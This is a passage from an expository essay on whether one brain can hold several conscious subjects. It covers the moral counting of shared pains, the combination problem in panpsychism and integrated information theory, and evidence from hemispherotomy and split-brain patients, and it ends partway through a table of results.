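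The reply is consistent, but it weakens the original idea. Holism seems plausible because we notice that our other experiences affect how something tastes. But on this reply, the smaller subject's experience is affected by something it doesn't experience. Roelofs's thesis makes this a little less strange by comparing unity with the way we perceive partly hidden objects. When a dog stands behind a fence, we see it as continuing behind the slats. Roelofs suggests that each of a person's experiences similarly indicates the others it is unified with. A smaller subject's experiences might then indicate experiences that the subject doesn't have.

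### How to count a shared pain

Sharing also matters morally. If many subjects in one head feel the same pain, it is unclear whether the pain is worse than if only one felt it. Jonathan Simon argues that if conscious subjects overlapped, people with more neurons would contain more minds and so would matter more, which he thinks is absurd.

The difference could be large. Suppose one workspace has a million neurons, another has ten per cent more, and each could lose any ten and still qualify. By the formula in the previous section, the larger one contains about 2.6 times as many qualifying systems. If every system were a subject and every subject's pain counted separately, one person's headache would be 2.6 times as bad as another's just because their workspace was ten per cent larger.

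Roelofs and the philosopher Jeff Sebo propose counting experiences instead of subjects. As Mørch explains, overlap increases the number of subjects who have a pain, but not the number of pains. If only the number of pains matters, the extra neurons make no difference.

Counting a shared experience once seems right when two subjects share nearly all their experiences, but less so when they share very little. Suppose Ann and Ben share the ache of one tooth and nothing else. Both are suffering, and counting the ache once seems unfair to one of them. A dentist who counted it once might treat two strangers with milder toothaches before them.

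A defender of the proposal can answer that most of what makes toothache bad isn't the sensation. Ann can't sleep and dreads the dentist, while Ben can't concentrate and loses his temper with his children. These states aren't shared, so they count separately. With two nearly identical workspaces in one head, almost everything is shared, and counting it once gives the right result.

This answer needs a modest holism, on which the unpleasantness of a sensation depends on the rest of the person's mind. If the sensation itself also changed with the rest of the mind, as Basile claims, Ann and Ben might not share it at all. And if some of the badness belongs to the sensation itself, counting that part once still gives one of them slightly too little weight. Someone might also object that a pain matters only because it is bad for whoever has it, in which case it seems we should count the sufferers.

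The proposal helps with Simon's worry only if the overlapping subjects share their pains. If Mørch is right that sharing is impossible, a physicalist who still believes in many subjects per head has to say that each has its own pain, which again makes the larger person's headache worse.

### Credences about hidden subjects

Some researchers have tried to estimate how much hidden subjects should affect practical decisions. In two reports, the research institute Rethink Priorities considers whether some brains contain more than one subject.

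In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules examine the hypothesis that parts of a brain have experiences that the person or animal can't access or report. The argument for it has two premises: some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation, and anything that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious as part of a larger conscious system. IIT's exclusion rule conflicts with the second premise.

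A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If there were one subject for every 220 million neurons, a human brain would contain roughly 400 subjects. Suppose someone gives each premise a credence of 0.2, meaning that she thinks it 20% likely to be true. Treating the two as independent, she gives the argument a credence of 0.04, and the expected number of subjects in a human brain is

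0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

If 10,000 neurons were enough, as they might be in some insects, the number would be much larger. With a credence of only 0.05 in each premise and in the claim that 10,000 neurons are enough, the expected number is about 1,076.

These credences are illustrations, and Fischer and colleagues describe their own as very low, partly because functionalists usually require a conscious state to have the right relations to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. Few groups of neurons have such relations, however complicated their activity is. Fischer and colleagues also doubt that the hypothesis would change which charities do the most good, since chickens would have hidden subjects too. They cite estimates that campaigns for chickens are at least 5,000 times as cost-effective as the best health charities if human and chicken welfare count equally, and even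 a factor of 400 in favour of humans is much smaller than that.

The calculation divides the brain into non-overlapping blocks. If overlapping blocks also counted, the number of subjects would be vastly higher. Counting each shared pain once would remove much of that increase, but it wouldn't reduce the original 400, because non-overlapping blocks would presumably have separate pains.

In the other report, Gottlieb looks at octopuses, whose arms can do much without direction from the central brain. He gives a credence of 0.025 to the hypothesis that an octopus normally contains up to nine subjects capable of feeling good or bad, one for the brain and one for each arm. He gives 0.035 to the hypothesis that it does so only in rare conditions, such as when its arms have been cut off. He would go as high as 0.1 for the claim that a person contains several subjects after surgeons disconnect the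 brain's hemispheres. Even if an octopus contains nine subjects whenever the first hypothesis is true, a credence of 0.025 gives an expected total of only 1.2 subjects per octopus.

There is little evidence that octopus arms are conscious. An octopus injected with acid in one arm grooms the injured spot and stops when it receives a local anaesthetic, which suggests that it feels pain. But the central brain processes the signals from the injury, so the pain may be "felt in the arm but not by the arm". A severed arm still pulls away from a pin, but the legs of people with complete spinal injuries also withdraw from painful stimuli, and those people feel nothing in their legs.

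The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks an octopus may contain more than one subject in some situations, and that these subjects are partially unified in their feelings. If so, they could share a single pain. On Roelofs and Sebo's way of counting, hurting the octopus would then not be several times as bad just because several subjects felt the pain.

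## How many subjects could become one: the combination problem

Even if two subjects can share an experience, that doesn't explain how several subjects could make up a single subject. William James raised this difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), and philosophers still start from his examples.

### James's hundred feelings

James imagined packing a hundred feelings together as closely as possible. Each would remain the feeling it was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", with no awareness of the other 99. If a feeling belonging to the whole group then appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first. James allowed that the hundred might, "by a curious physical law", be a signal for its creation, but he thought nobody could deduce the new feeling from the old ones.

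In his other example, twelve men each learn one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, and however hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence.

Goff points out in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem* that James also had a more general reason for his conclusion. James didn't believe that anything combines. In his view, water is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions, and its apparently new properties are the effects of those atoms on other things, such as our sense organs. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, thinks this adds little to the case against combined minds, because most philosophers believe that molecules exist whether or not anyone observes them. But the examples don't depend on James's general view, because someone who accepts that atoms make up a molecule may still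 find it hard to see how twelve men could make up a thinker of the sentence.

Connecting the men's brains would change the example, because each man's thoughts would then affect the others'. James would presumably say that this only changes what the twelve men think and doesn't create a thirteenth thinker. His opponents need to find a relation between subjects that does more than change their thoughts.

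### Why panpsychists face the problem first

Panpsychism is the view that fundamental physical things, such as electrons and quarks, are conscious. Its supporters claim only that there is something, however simple, that it is like to be an electron, not that electrons think or remember.

Goff bases his argument for panpsychism on the limits of physics. Physicists can tell us that an electron resists acceleration and repels other electrons, but this describes only what electrons do. We know the inner nature of only our own conscious states, and Goff thinks the simplest hypothesis is that everything else has a nature of the same general kind. Philosophers call this version Russellian panpsychism, after Bertrand Russell, who pointed out that physics describes only how things relate to one another.

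Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, explains the appeal of Russellian panpsychism, the view that experience is what physical things are in themselves. Physicalists struggle to explain why any physical process should involve experience. Dualists can treat experience as something extra, but they struggle to explain how it could affect our bodies, since physical events already seem to have sufficient physical causes. Russellian panpsychism seems to avoid both difficulties.

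The problems of physicalism and dualism return when panpsychists try to explain human experience. Constitutive panpsychists hold that your experience is just many simple experiences in the right arrangement. Like physicalists, they must then explain why that arrangement amounts to your experience. Emergent panpsychists hold that the simple experiences cause a new one, which is yours. But if the simple experiences already account for everything the particles in your body do, your experience has no effects left to produce, which was the dualists' problem.

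Other theorists face some of the same problems. Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that everyone has to explain how experiences become unified, how they acquire structure and how new ranges of qualities arise. That these problems are so widespread suggests that we are all ignorant of some key facts about how minds combine. Roelofs adds that physicalists need to explain how consciousness in the two hemispheres relates to consciousness in the whole brain, or how a nation's consciousness, if it has any, relates to that of its citizens.

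Physicalists face an easier version of the problem. Suppose surgeons join Ann's brain to Ben's, and Ann, Ben and the pair are all conscious. A physicalist can say that the physical facts about the pair determine its experience directly, rather than through Ann's and Ben's experiences. But if Ann and the pair both have a toothache, this is hardly a coincidence, and the physicalist still has to explain how the two toothaches are related.

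### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers divides the combination problem into three questions: how small subjects could make up a large one, which qualities the large subject experiences, and how its experience comes to have the structure it does. James's examples mainly concern the first, and answering it would still leave the other two to explain.

Panpsychists have to explain how a few basic qualities of experience could produce the many that people have. The standard model of physics has about 17 kinds of fundamental particle, which suggests a similarly small number of basic qualities. Yet people experience a seemingly endless variety of colours, sounds, smells and emotions. One answer is that every quality we know is a mixture of a few basic ones. But mixing normally requires one thing to have both ingredients. A surface that is somewhat red and somewhat white is pink, but putting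 a red cup next to a white cup doesn't make anything pink. Similarly, if Ann sees red and Ben sees white, it isn't clear why the pair should see pink.

Roelofs's blog post *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* suggests that experiences can blend. When you see a red patch beside a yellow one, you experience the two colours together and can tell them apart. But you might also experience them together without being able to pick out either, and perhaps this sometimes happens when you see orange. Roelofs compares this with two unfamiliar smells that seem like one. A reader objected that two substances in the air could cause a single experience, which wouldn't show that one experience consists of two others. Roelofs agreed that such examples need care, but thinks that some experiences do consist of others. It is hard to see how we could identify these by introspection, since we can't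 pick out the ingredients of a blend.

The problem of structure is that experience and the brain seem to be organised differently. A tomato looks like a single round patch, but the brain of someone who sees it contains billions of particles in a different arrangement. If her experience consisted of the particles' experiences, we would expect it to have the particles' structure. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that experience has the structure of the information in the brain, which may represent a round patch without being round. But he doesn't see why tiny experiences should combine according to how the brain organises information.

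The same question arises on a larger scale when brains are joined. If Ann is looking at a garden and Ben at a street, a combined subject might see the two scenes side by side, one on top of the other, or with no spatial relation. Even if we knew exactly what Ann and Ben each see, we couldn't tell from that how the combined subject would see the two scenes.

Chalmers warns that most proposals address only one of these problems, usually the subject problem, and that solutions to different problems might be incompatible.

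### Small subjects without the large one

Chalmers turns James's point about subjects into an argument, building on earlier work by Goff. It can be put as follows:

1. For any group of subjects, we can conceive of them existing, with exactly the experiences they have, while no other subject exists.
2. If we can conceive of this, it is possible.
3. So any group of subjects could exist, with those experiences, without a further subject.
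4. If small subjects made up a large one, they couldn't exist, with those experiences, without it.
5. So small subjects never make up a large one.

The argument also has to allow for physical facts, because panpsychists can say that the arrangement of the small subjects matters. We then have to conceive of an exact physical copy of you in which every particle has the same simple experience as its counterpart in you, but there is no experience of being you. Chalmers still finds step 1 quite plausible with this addition.

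Goff defends step 2 by comparing subjects with Lego bricks. He once claimed that we can't conceive of seven bricks piled up without a tower. In contrast, we can easily conceive of seven subjects, each seeing a different colour of the spectrum, without an eighth who sees white. He later decided that we can conceive of the bricks without the tower, because James's view that nothing ever combines isn't self-contradictory.

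Goff now thinks the difference lies in whether we fully understand what we are conceiving of. Someone who has never studied chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, even though it is impossible, because the ordinary concept of water doesn't reveal what water is. Likewise, the concept of a Lego brick doesn't reveal which atoms the plastic consists of. But when you attend to a pain, he argues, you learn what it is for something to feel that way. If you fully understand a situation and can still conceive of it, it is possible.

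Physicalists can reject step 2, because many of them think that pain is a state of the brain and that attending to a pain doesn't reveal this. Panpsychists can't reject it as easily, because many of them rely on a similar inference to reject physicalism. They can conceive of a physical copy of a person with no consciousness, and they infer that such a copy is possible.

If the argument works, it shows only that Ann's and Ben's experiences, together with the physical facts, don't guarantee a third subject. The joined pair of brains could still be a subject, because there might be a law of nature that joining two brains in the right way always produces one.

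### A bond between subjects

According to Goff's bonding view, step 1 seems plausible only because we imagine a hundred feelings as close together or affecting one another, but not as bonded. As Mørch explains, physicists describe how things are related, but not what those relations are in themselves. We know the nature of some things in our brains through experience, but we never observe the nature of the relations between them. If we could, we would supposedly see that bonded subjects have to make up a larger one. The smaller subjects continue to exist, so bonding Ann to Ben would give us three subjects.

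Chalmers suggests unity as a natural candidate for the bond that combines subjects. Goff had doubted that we could form any positive idea of this bond, beyond calling it whatever makes subjects combine. Miller disagrees in *Forming a Positive Concept of the Phenomenal Bonding Relation for Constitutive Panpsychism* (2017), and argues that we can't conceive of a "phenomenally bonded zombie", a whole that feels nothing even though its parts are conscious and bonded.

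If the bond is unity, Miller is surely right. But saying that Ann's toothache is unified with Ben's view of the street already implies that somebody experiences both. We still don't know what the surgeon would have to do to make that happen. And if Mørch's argument from the previous section is correct, unity with outside experiences would end Ann and Ben as separate subjects, which is not what the bonding view is meant to achieve.

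Chalmers also doubts that any basic physical relation connects the right things to serve as the bond. Spatial relations connect everything in the universe, and causal chains connect most of it. We would expect one enormous subject if the bond is transitive, and a huge number of tiny overlapping subjects, with none corresponding to a whole person, if it isn't. To produce exactly one subject per person, the bond would have to connect the subjects within each person but not extend beyond that person.

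Goff proposes that the bond is the spatial relation and accepts that every group of particles is conscious. Ann and Ben would then already be part of one subject in the waiting room, as would any two people on opposite sides of the world. Mørch finds such subjects hard to make sense of. If two people are fighting and each thinks the other is in the wrong, the pair would have both thoughts at once. She admits this isn't decisive, and one person can have conflicting thoughts too. A more serious drawback for our purposes is that joining two brains would make no difference to whether the pair was a subject.

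### Subjects that fuse

On the fusion view, mentioned earlier as a way to keep consciousness intrinsic, the original subjects merge into a new one, like two drops of water.

Seager (2010), in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*, compares consciousness to mass. Every part of a rock has mass, but we don't add up the masses of all the overlapping parts, because each part contributes its mass to the whole. The mass of a whole also isn't always the sum of its parts' masses. A hydrogen atom has slightly less mass than a separate proton and electron, because it takes energy to pull them apart. So a whole can have a property that depends on its parts and their interactions, without every overlapping part adding a further amount to count. Seager hopes that something similar is true of consciousness, since all of a brain except 100,000 scattered neurons doesn't seem to be a second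 subject.

The comparison is imperfect because parts of a rock still have their own mass, whereas fused subjects no longer exist as subjects. If Ann and Ben fused, neither would be a smaller subject inside the new one. Fusion also happens over time, with several subjects existing before the right conditions arise and only one afterwards.

This avoids the argument about conceivability, because nobody claims that the small subjects make up the large one while it exists. For the same reason, Roelofs doesn't count fusion as combination. Chalmers sees a drawback, which is that the earlier subjects merely cause the later one. A different law of nature could have given a different result, or none, so fusion still depends on James's curious physical law.

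The fusion view avoids the problem of effects, since the new experience takes over the causal role of the old ones. But Chalmers argues that if experience is what physical things are in themselves, then several physical things should become one when several subjects do. Something like this happens in quantum entanglement, where only the whole system of particles has a complete state of its own. Seager cites entanglement and black holes as physical examples of fusion. However, there is no evidence of stable entanglement on the scale of a brain.

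Mørch thinks a fused whole could still have parts, provided it was more basic than they were. She concedes that no part of the brain clearly fits this description. If surgeons joined Ann's brain to Ben's, they would presumably find all the same neurons working much as before, and no sign that two subjects had become one.

Lewtas (2017), in *Building minds*, also describes combination as a transformation, but one that conserves consciousness. This would presumably rule out, for example, Ann and Ben fusing into a subject with less consciousness than either had alone. To apply the idea, we would need to know how to measure what is conserved.

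### A body with two brains

Roelofs keeps the small subjects and lets the whole share their experiences. Roelofs's blog post *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure* starts with the example of an ordinary person. It is natural to say that both you and your brain are conscious, although your brain is only part of you. Roelofs counts these as two subjects who share one stream of experience. We don't say that the solar system shares your experiences, although it also contains your brain.

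The difference seems to be that your brain controls your body and responds to what happens to it, but has almost no effect on the solar system as a whole. Roelofs turns this into a principle. A whole shares an experience with one of its parts to the extent that the part's connections let the experience respond to, control and coordinate with other events in the whole. The experience must also play much the same role in the whole as in the part.

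Roelofs then imagines a human body with one brain in its head and another in its foot. Suppose the head brain sees a dog and hears it bark, while the foot brain feels cold ground and an itch. Which of these experiences the body has depends on how the brains are connected to it:

- If only the head brain responds to the body's surroundings and controls its movements, the body sees the dog and hears the bark, but it doesn't feel the ground or the itch.
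- If only the foot brain does so, the body feels the ground and the itch but doesn't see or hear the dog.
- If the brains work together, with one watching the dog while the other keeps the body from slipping, the body has all four experiences.

In the last case there are three subjects. The two brains have two experiences each, and the body has four. Only four experiences occur in total, not eight, because the body's experiences are the same ones the brains have.

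The principle also allows gradual change. If the foot brain slowly gained influence over the body, the body would slowly come to share its experiences. Under IIT, however, any change from two subjects to one would be sudden, and there would never be three.

But the principle leaves open whether the body has its four experiences together. Roelofs points out that two well-trained people could control a robot smoothly without their experiences being any more unified than those of people in an ordinary conversation. A body with twelve cooperating brains, each thinking one word, might likewise have twelve thoughts but no thought of the whole sentence. Unity requires something more, perhaps like the dense connections between the two hemispheres of a brain. Roelofs suggests the integration of information as a candidate, but admits to having no well-developed theory of it.

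This principle applies to the sophisticated kind of consciousness that people and perhaps some groups have. For the very simple kind that panpsychists attribute to particles, Roelofs proposes a stronger principle, on which anything with a conscious part shares that part's experiences. Roelofs argues that arrangements of matter vary continuously from a brain to a table leg, with no natural place to draw a line, and that if consciousness is as fundamental as mass, it shouldn't depend on an arbitrary or fuzzy line. On this view, a table is conscious in this minimal sense, and so is all the air in a room. Roelofs adds that this doesn't increase the amount of consciousness in the world, because these subjects are only different ways of dividing up the same experiences.

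On this view, Ann and Ben already make up a subject before any surgeon connects them. The operation could make that subject's mind more organised and unified, but it couldn't create the subject.

Chalmers objects that we can conceive of the small subjects without any whole that shares their experiences, so the principles can't be established by reasoning alone. Roelofs could answer that the whole's experiences are nothing in addition to the parts' experiences, so anyone who conceives of the parts has already conceived of the whole, even if she doesn't describe it that way. This is a good answer for tables, which supposedly have many separate experiences and no unified mind. It works less well for people, because the unity of a person's experiences seems to be something in addition to the experiences themselves.

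### A conscious universe that divides

Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is the basic conscious subject and that human minds derive from it. They therefore don't need to explain how small subjects combine into a large one.

Cosmopsychists instead have to explain how the universe's experience gives rise to smaller subjects. Chalmers calls this the decomposition problem and thinks it is just as hard as the combination problem. It comes in the same three versions, since cosmopsychists also have to explain how the universe's experience could yield the particular qualities and structure of Ann's.

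We could probably reverse the conceivability argument as well. If one mind had every experience anyone has, all unified, that wouldn't seem to guarantee that there is also someone who has only Ann's experiences. Part of what makes Ann a separate subject is that she doesn't feel Ben's toothache, and the existence of a mind that has both her experiences and his doesn't explain why she has only her own. If Mørch is right that a unified experience can't contain a smaller subject, then Ann and the cosmopsychists' universal mind can't both exist.

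A more radical version identifies each of us with the universe, so that nothing has to divide. But then Ann and Ben are the same subject and should have the same experiences, which they apparently don't. Chalmers considers whether most of the universal consciousness is somehow hidden from each of us, but this brings back the problem of how one subject divides into many.

For a cosmopsychist, a surgeon who joined two brains would be removing a division rather than creating a unity. This makes it less mysterious that two people could become one, but we would still want to know why they were divided and why a bundle of nerve fibres would remove the division.

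### When subjects combine and how

A rule for when subjects combine is different from an explanation of how they combine. A cook may know that cream turns into butter after about ten minutes of churning without knowing why, and a chemist may know how droplets of fat stick together without knowing whether a particular batch has been churned long enough. The bonding and fusion views are attempts to explain how subjects combine, but both lack a good rule for when they do.

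According to IIT, several subjects become one when the whole they form has more integrated information than any system that overlaps with it, including its parts. Mørch notes that this rule can be tested to some extent, because it predicts that a person loses consciousness when the integrated information of the relevant brain area falls below that of its parts.

She suggests adding the rule to either view. On the bonding view, the bond could be the kind of causal relation that holds between the units of a complex, which would avoid a single subject the size of the universe. On the fusion view, high integration would make a whole more unified than its parts in a physical sense, without requiring entanglement in the brain.

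The explanation would still be incomplete. Chalmers objects that IIT's relations aren't fundamental, because they depend on many simpler causal relations. If the bond is built from simpler relations that aren't bonds, we need to know how those combine. Mørch replies that we might understand this if we knew what causal relations are in themselves, but we don't know that. Alternatively, Mørch suggests, there might be a law by which causal relations change when they become part of a complex, but that would add another rule.

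Mørch reads Tononi and Koch as implying that IIT could solve the whole combination problem by itself. It might, if its exclusion rule followed from self-evident facts about experience, since anyone who understood those facts would then see why subjects combine when they do. But the rule seems to need further premises. Chalmers suggests that IIT's principle could instead be a fundamental law of nature, which would make it a precise version of the law James imagined. We could then use it to work out whether Ann and Ben had become one subject, but the new subject would still be a new fact that nobody could deduce from the old facts alone.

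### The coarse-graining problem

Mørch argues that IIT and Russellian panpsychism are incompatible as they stand, although they seem compatible because both attribute consciousness to very simple things.

Suppose one brain has ordinary neurons and another has silicon ones that affect each other in exactly the same way. Suppose also that both brains have the most integrated information at the grain of neurons. The conflict then arises in four steps:

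1. Under IIT, nothing below that grain affects the brains' experiences, so the two brains have the same experience.
2. Under Russellian panpsychism, a thing's experiences are its intrinsic properties, and together with the laws of nature they determine how it is disposed to behave.
3. The two brains are disposed to behave differently on a small scale. For example, they respond differently to microscopic measurements and decompose in different ways.
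4. So the two brains must differ in experience somewhere.

Under the exclusion rule, the atoms can't be conscious because they are parts of a conscious system. So we can't solve the problem by saying that the atoms have different experiences even though the brains don't.

Without the exclusion rule, there would again be many overlapping subjects. Mørch thinks measuring integrated information only at the grain of particles would be no better. A brain would then probably score lower than its individual neurons or small groups of them, so each head would contain thousands or perhaps billions of separate subjects, none of which would be the person.

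She proposes changing one of the two principles instead. The first option is to apply the exclusion rule separately at each grain. Conscious systems couldn't overlap at the same grain, but a conscious brain could contain conscious particles. A coarser grain would count only if it had more integrated information than every finer one. This still rules out most of the overlapping systems. For example, a brain and the same brain minus one neuron are both systems of neurons, so they couldn't both be conscious.

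For joined brains, the result would depend on the grain. If Ann, Ben and the pair all had their highest scores at the grain of neurons, the pair would be conscious only if the two people weren't. But if the pair scored higher at a coarser grain, and each person had the highest score at the grain of neurons, this version of the rule seems to allow all three to be conscious.

The first option doesn't solve a general problem for constitutive panpsychism, which concerns what experience is like. Suppose you see the smallest patch of green that you can experience, and it looks perfectly uniform. If your experience consists of the experiences of particles, the patch might really consist of tiny blue and yellow ones. But many panpsychists believe that an experience can't be different from how it seems, so your experience couldn't be both uniform and patchy.

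The second option is that the fine structure of the brain affects the qualities of experience but not their arrangement. Mørch observes that experience has less structure than the brain's particles but seems to have too many qualities to come from so few kinds of particle. Perhaps the missing structure shows up as the extra qualities. Someone with silicon neurons would then see tomatoes and grass in colours that we can't imagine, but the two would look as different to her as red and green do to us. Her pains would also feel different from ours but be just as bad.

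Nobody knows how an arrangement of particles could appear in experience as a shade of colour, and IIT's mathematics doesn't separate qualities from structure in this way. Still, Mørch tentatively prefers this unexplained link to the contradiction in the first option. If she is right, two brains could have the same causal graph at the grain of neurons but different experiences, so causal-graph invariance is false at that grain.

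## What divided and joined brains show

Surgeons have never joined two people's brains, but they sometimes separate the hemispheres of one brain, and one well-known pair of twins has a band of tissue connecting their brains. Researchers can use these cases to check some of the claims about joining conscious systems.

### One hemisphere is enough

Some children have severe epilepsy that starts in one damaged hemisphere. Surgeons used to remove the hemisphere (hemispherectomy). They now prefer hemispherotomy, which leaves the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply but cuts its connections to the rest of the brain. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, explain that the other hemisphere continues to support consciousness. The children recover at least some movement and sensation, and they can think and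 describe how they feel.

Doctors can also anesthetize one hemisphere for a few minutes by injecting a drug, a procedure called the Wada test, and they can later do the same to the other. Colombo and colleagues cite this test, along with hemispherectomy and brain injuries, as evidence that one hemisphere is sufficient for consciousness. The evidence is weaker when the drug reaches the hemisphere that controls speech, because the patient usually can't speak until the drug wears off.

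If either hemisphere could support consciousness alone, an ordinary brain contains two joined systems that would each qualify separately. This is the closest human case to the joining of two conscious systems. The match is imperfect because the hemispheres developed together and both depend on the brainstem. In children who lose a hemisphere, the remaining one may have taken over some of the other's work, so we can't infer from these cases that either half of an adult's brain could support consciousness immediately after losing the other.

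### Cortex without connections

After a child has a hemispherotomy, it is unclear whether the disconnected hemisphere is still conscious. It receives nothing from the senses, except smell in some cases, and it controls no muscles, so the child can't report any experience the hemisphere might have. Two earlier brain-scanning studies found that the disconnected cortex kept much of its normal pattern of coordinated activity. One research team suggested the hemisphere might be an "island of awareness", with dreamlike experiences. But Colombo and colleagues point out that such patterns can persist in comas and under general anaesthesia.

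One study compared scalp electrical recordings from ten awake children before and after brain surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. Between 7 and 35 months later, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves like those of deep sleep. On a measure of how concentrated activity is at low frequencies, the isolated cortex fell between the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep in 44 healthy children. The opposite hemisphere was within the range for healthy awake children.

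This suggests but can't prove that the isolated cortex has little or no consciousness. Colombo and colleagues mention a survey of sleep studies in which people reported no experience from the deepest stage only about 70% of the time. They also mention Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition in which people are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp recordings can also miss small areas of waking activity, and the isolated cortex was already damaged before surgery.

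If the isolated cortex is unconscious, a system can stop being conscious when it loses its outside connections, even though its internal wiring is intact. Colombo and colleagues think the important connections were those from deeper structures such as the thalamus, because the healthy hemisphere also lost its links to the isolated one but stayed awake. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on what happens inside a system could reply that these inputs merely keep the cortex working, much as blood does. The criterion would then have to concern what the neurons can do in their present condition, not just how they are connected.

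### The classic split-brain experiments

In a callosotomy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres, but both hemispheres keep their connections to the brainstem, the senses and the body. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation of Sleep Slow Waves*, a study of split-brain patients, found that this surgery isn't enough to let one hemisphere sleep while the other is awake. A complete callosotomy is therefore much closer to the reverse of joining two conscious systems than a hemispherotomy is.

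Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing split-brain patients in the 1960s, as Fernandez (2025) recounts in *New findings in split-brain science*. Each hemisphere mainly receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak. So a patient who holds a comb in her left hand with her eyes closed can't say what it is, but she runs it through her hair when asked to use it.

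Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, describe a patient known as JW, who saw the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. Both words affected what he drew, but his drawings never combined them into a hot dog. The case resembles James's example of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence, with no awareness of the whole sentence anywhere.

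Split-brain patients do better than other people on some tests. In a 1985 experiment, patients remembered two sequences of visual patterns, one on each side, while people with intact brains couldn't keep track of both. In a 1994 experiment, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, but dividing it didn't help people with intact brains.

Volz and colleagues conclude that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. They point out that patients can match a picture shown on the left with a related object, or remember it, even though they can't name it. They find it hard to believe that anyone could do this without experiencing the picture. That judgement depends on how much a brain can do unconsciously. The experiments show that the hemispheres process information separately, but not that each has experiences.

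### Answers across the whole visual field

If the hemispheres are as separate as the classic experiments suggest, a patient should be able to respond to something on her left only with her left hand. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) found in *Split brain* that this isn't always true. They tested two patients after surgery that had completely cut the corpus callosum. According to the British Psychological Society, they ran five experiments in which the patients answered aloud or by pointing.

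The patients could tell when something appeared anywhere in the visual field. They also did much better than chance at reporting what it was and where, whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. But they couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided the patients' perception without dividing their consciousness. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto estimates that the separated hemispheres exchange perhaps one bit, or one yes-or-no answer, per second. If he is right, a unified consciousness doesn't need much information to pass between the hemispheres.

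Volz and colleagues think the patients could have given these answers without a unified consciousness, in several ways:

- One hemisphere can cue the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face that an observer might not notice.
- Either hemisphere can control either hand well enough to point, so the hemisphere that saw the object may have moved the "wrong" hand.
- Connections deep in the brain, which a callosotomy leaves intact, may carry rough information about where things are.

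Pinto and colleagues replied that cueing should take time, yet their patients responded about equally fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had practised for many years since surgery. They added that Pinto and colleagues reported no reaction times for most of the spoken answers, where a delay would be especially informative. In a 1971 experiment, a patient called LB could name numbers from 2 to 9 shown on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until a number stood out.

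The two groups even describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say that when the answer had to come from the hemisphere that hadn't seen the object, the patient could report where it was but not what it was. They argue that we should expect this from cueing, since a glance can indicate an object's location much more easily than its identity.

In *Split-Brain*, de Haan and colleagues (2020) report that every patient tested so far can detect and locate things across the whole visual field. When patients in earlier studies said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they saw something but couldn't identify it. So the classic reports don't show that the speaking part of the patient had no experience of that side.

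More recent results have not settled the dispute. Pinto, Villa and colleagues still argue in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that conscious processes remain unified. But Michael Miller, in an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), says that some new patients showed no sign of unified control when they tried a version of the 2017 task while a camera tracked their eyes.

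### One subject, two, or two that overlap

On the first reading of these experiments, a split-brain patient is one subject with divided perception. This explains why patients act like one person in daily life. But if one subject sees a square on the left and a circle on the right, it is strange that she can't say whether they match. A supporter could reply that she has both experiences, but not together. Then the experiences aren't unified, and it is unclear why they should belong to one subject. The claim that there is one conscious "agent" may mean only that something controls the whole body.

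According to Volz and colleagues, there are two streams of consciousness, which interact through cueing and the deeper connections. Two subjects would naturally fail to compare two shapes if neither subject saw both. Their smooth cooperation is harder to account for, and Volz and colleagues agree that it needs more explanation.

Alternatively, the two subjects may share some experiences, which is called partial unity. For instance, the deeper connections might produce a single experience of a flash on the left that belongs to both subjects, while only one of them sees its shape. This would fit the finding that patients locate things better than they compare them, but so would two subjects who each have their own experience of the flash. More tests of what patients can report would not distinguish these possibilities, because both subjects would report a flash either way.

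### A centimetre of fibres

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports bedside tests of four patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three, NR, TJ and LJ. In the fourth, BT, a problem with an artery made the surgeon stop early, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. Because fibres there are associated with vision, Bekir and colleagues expected BT to be able to combine what he saw on the two sides, but not what he felt with his two hands.

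The table gives the number of correct answers and the number of attempts.

| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count fingers on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Count fingers on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Show where a touch was, on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Show where a touch was, on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
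| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

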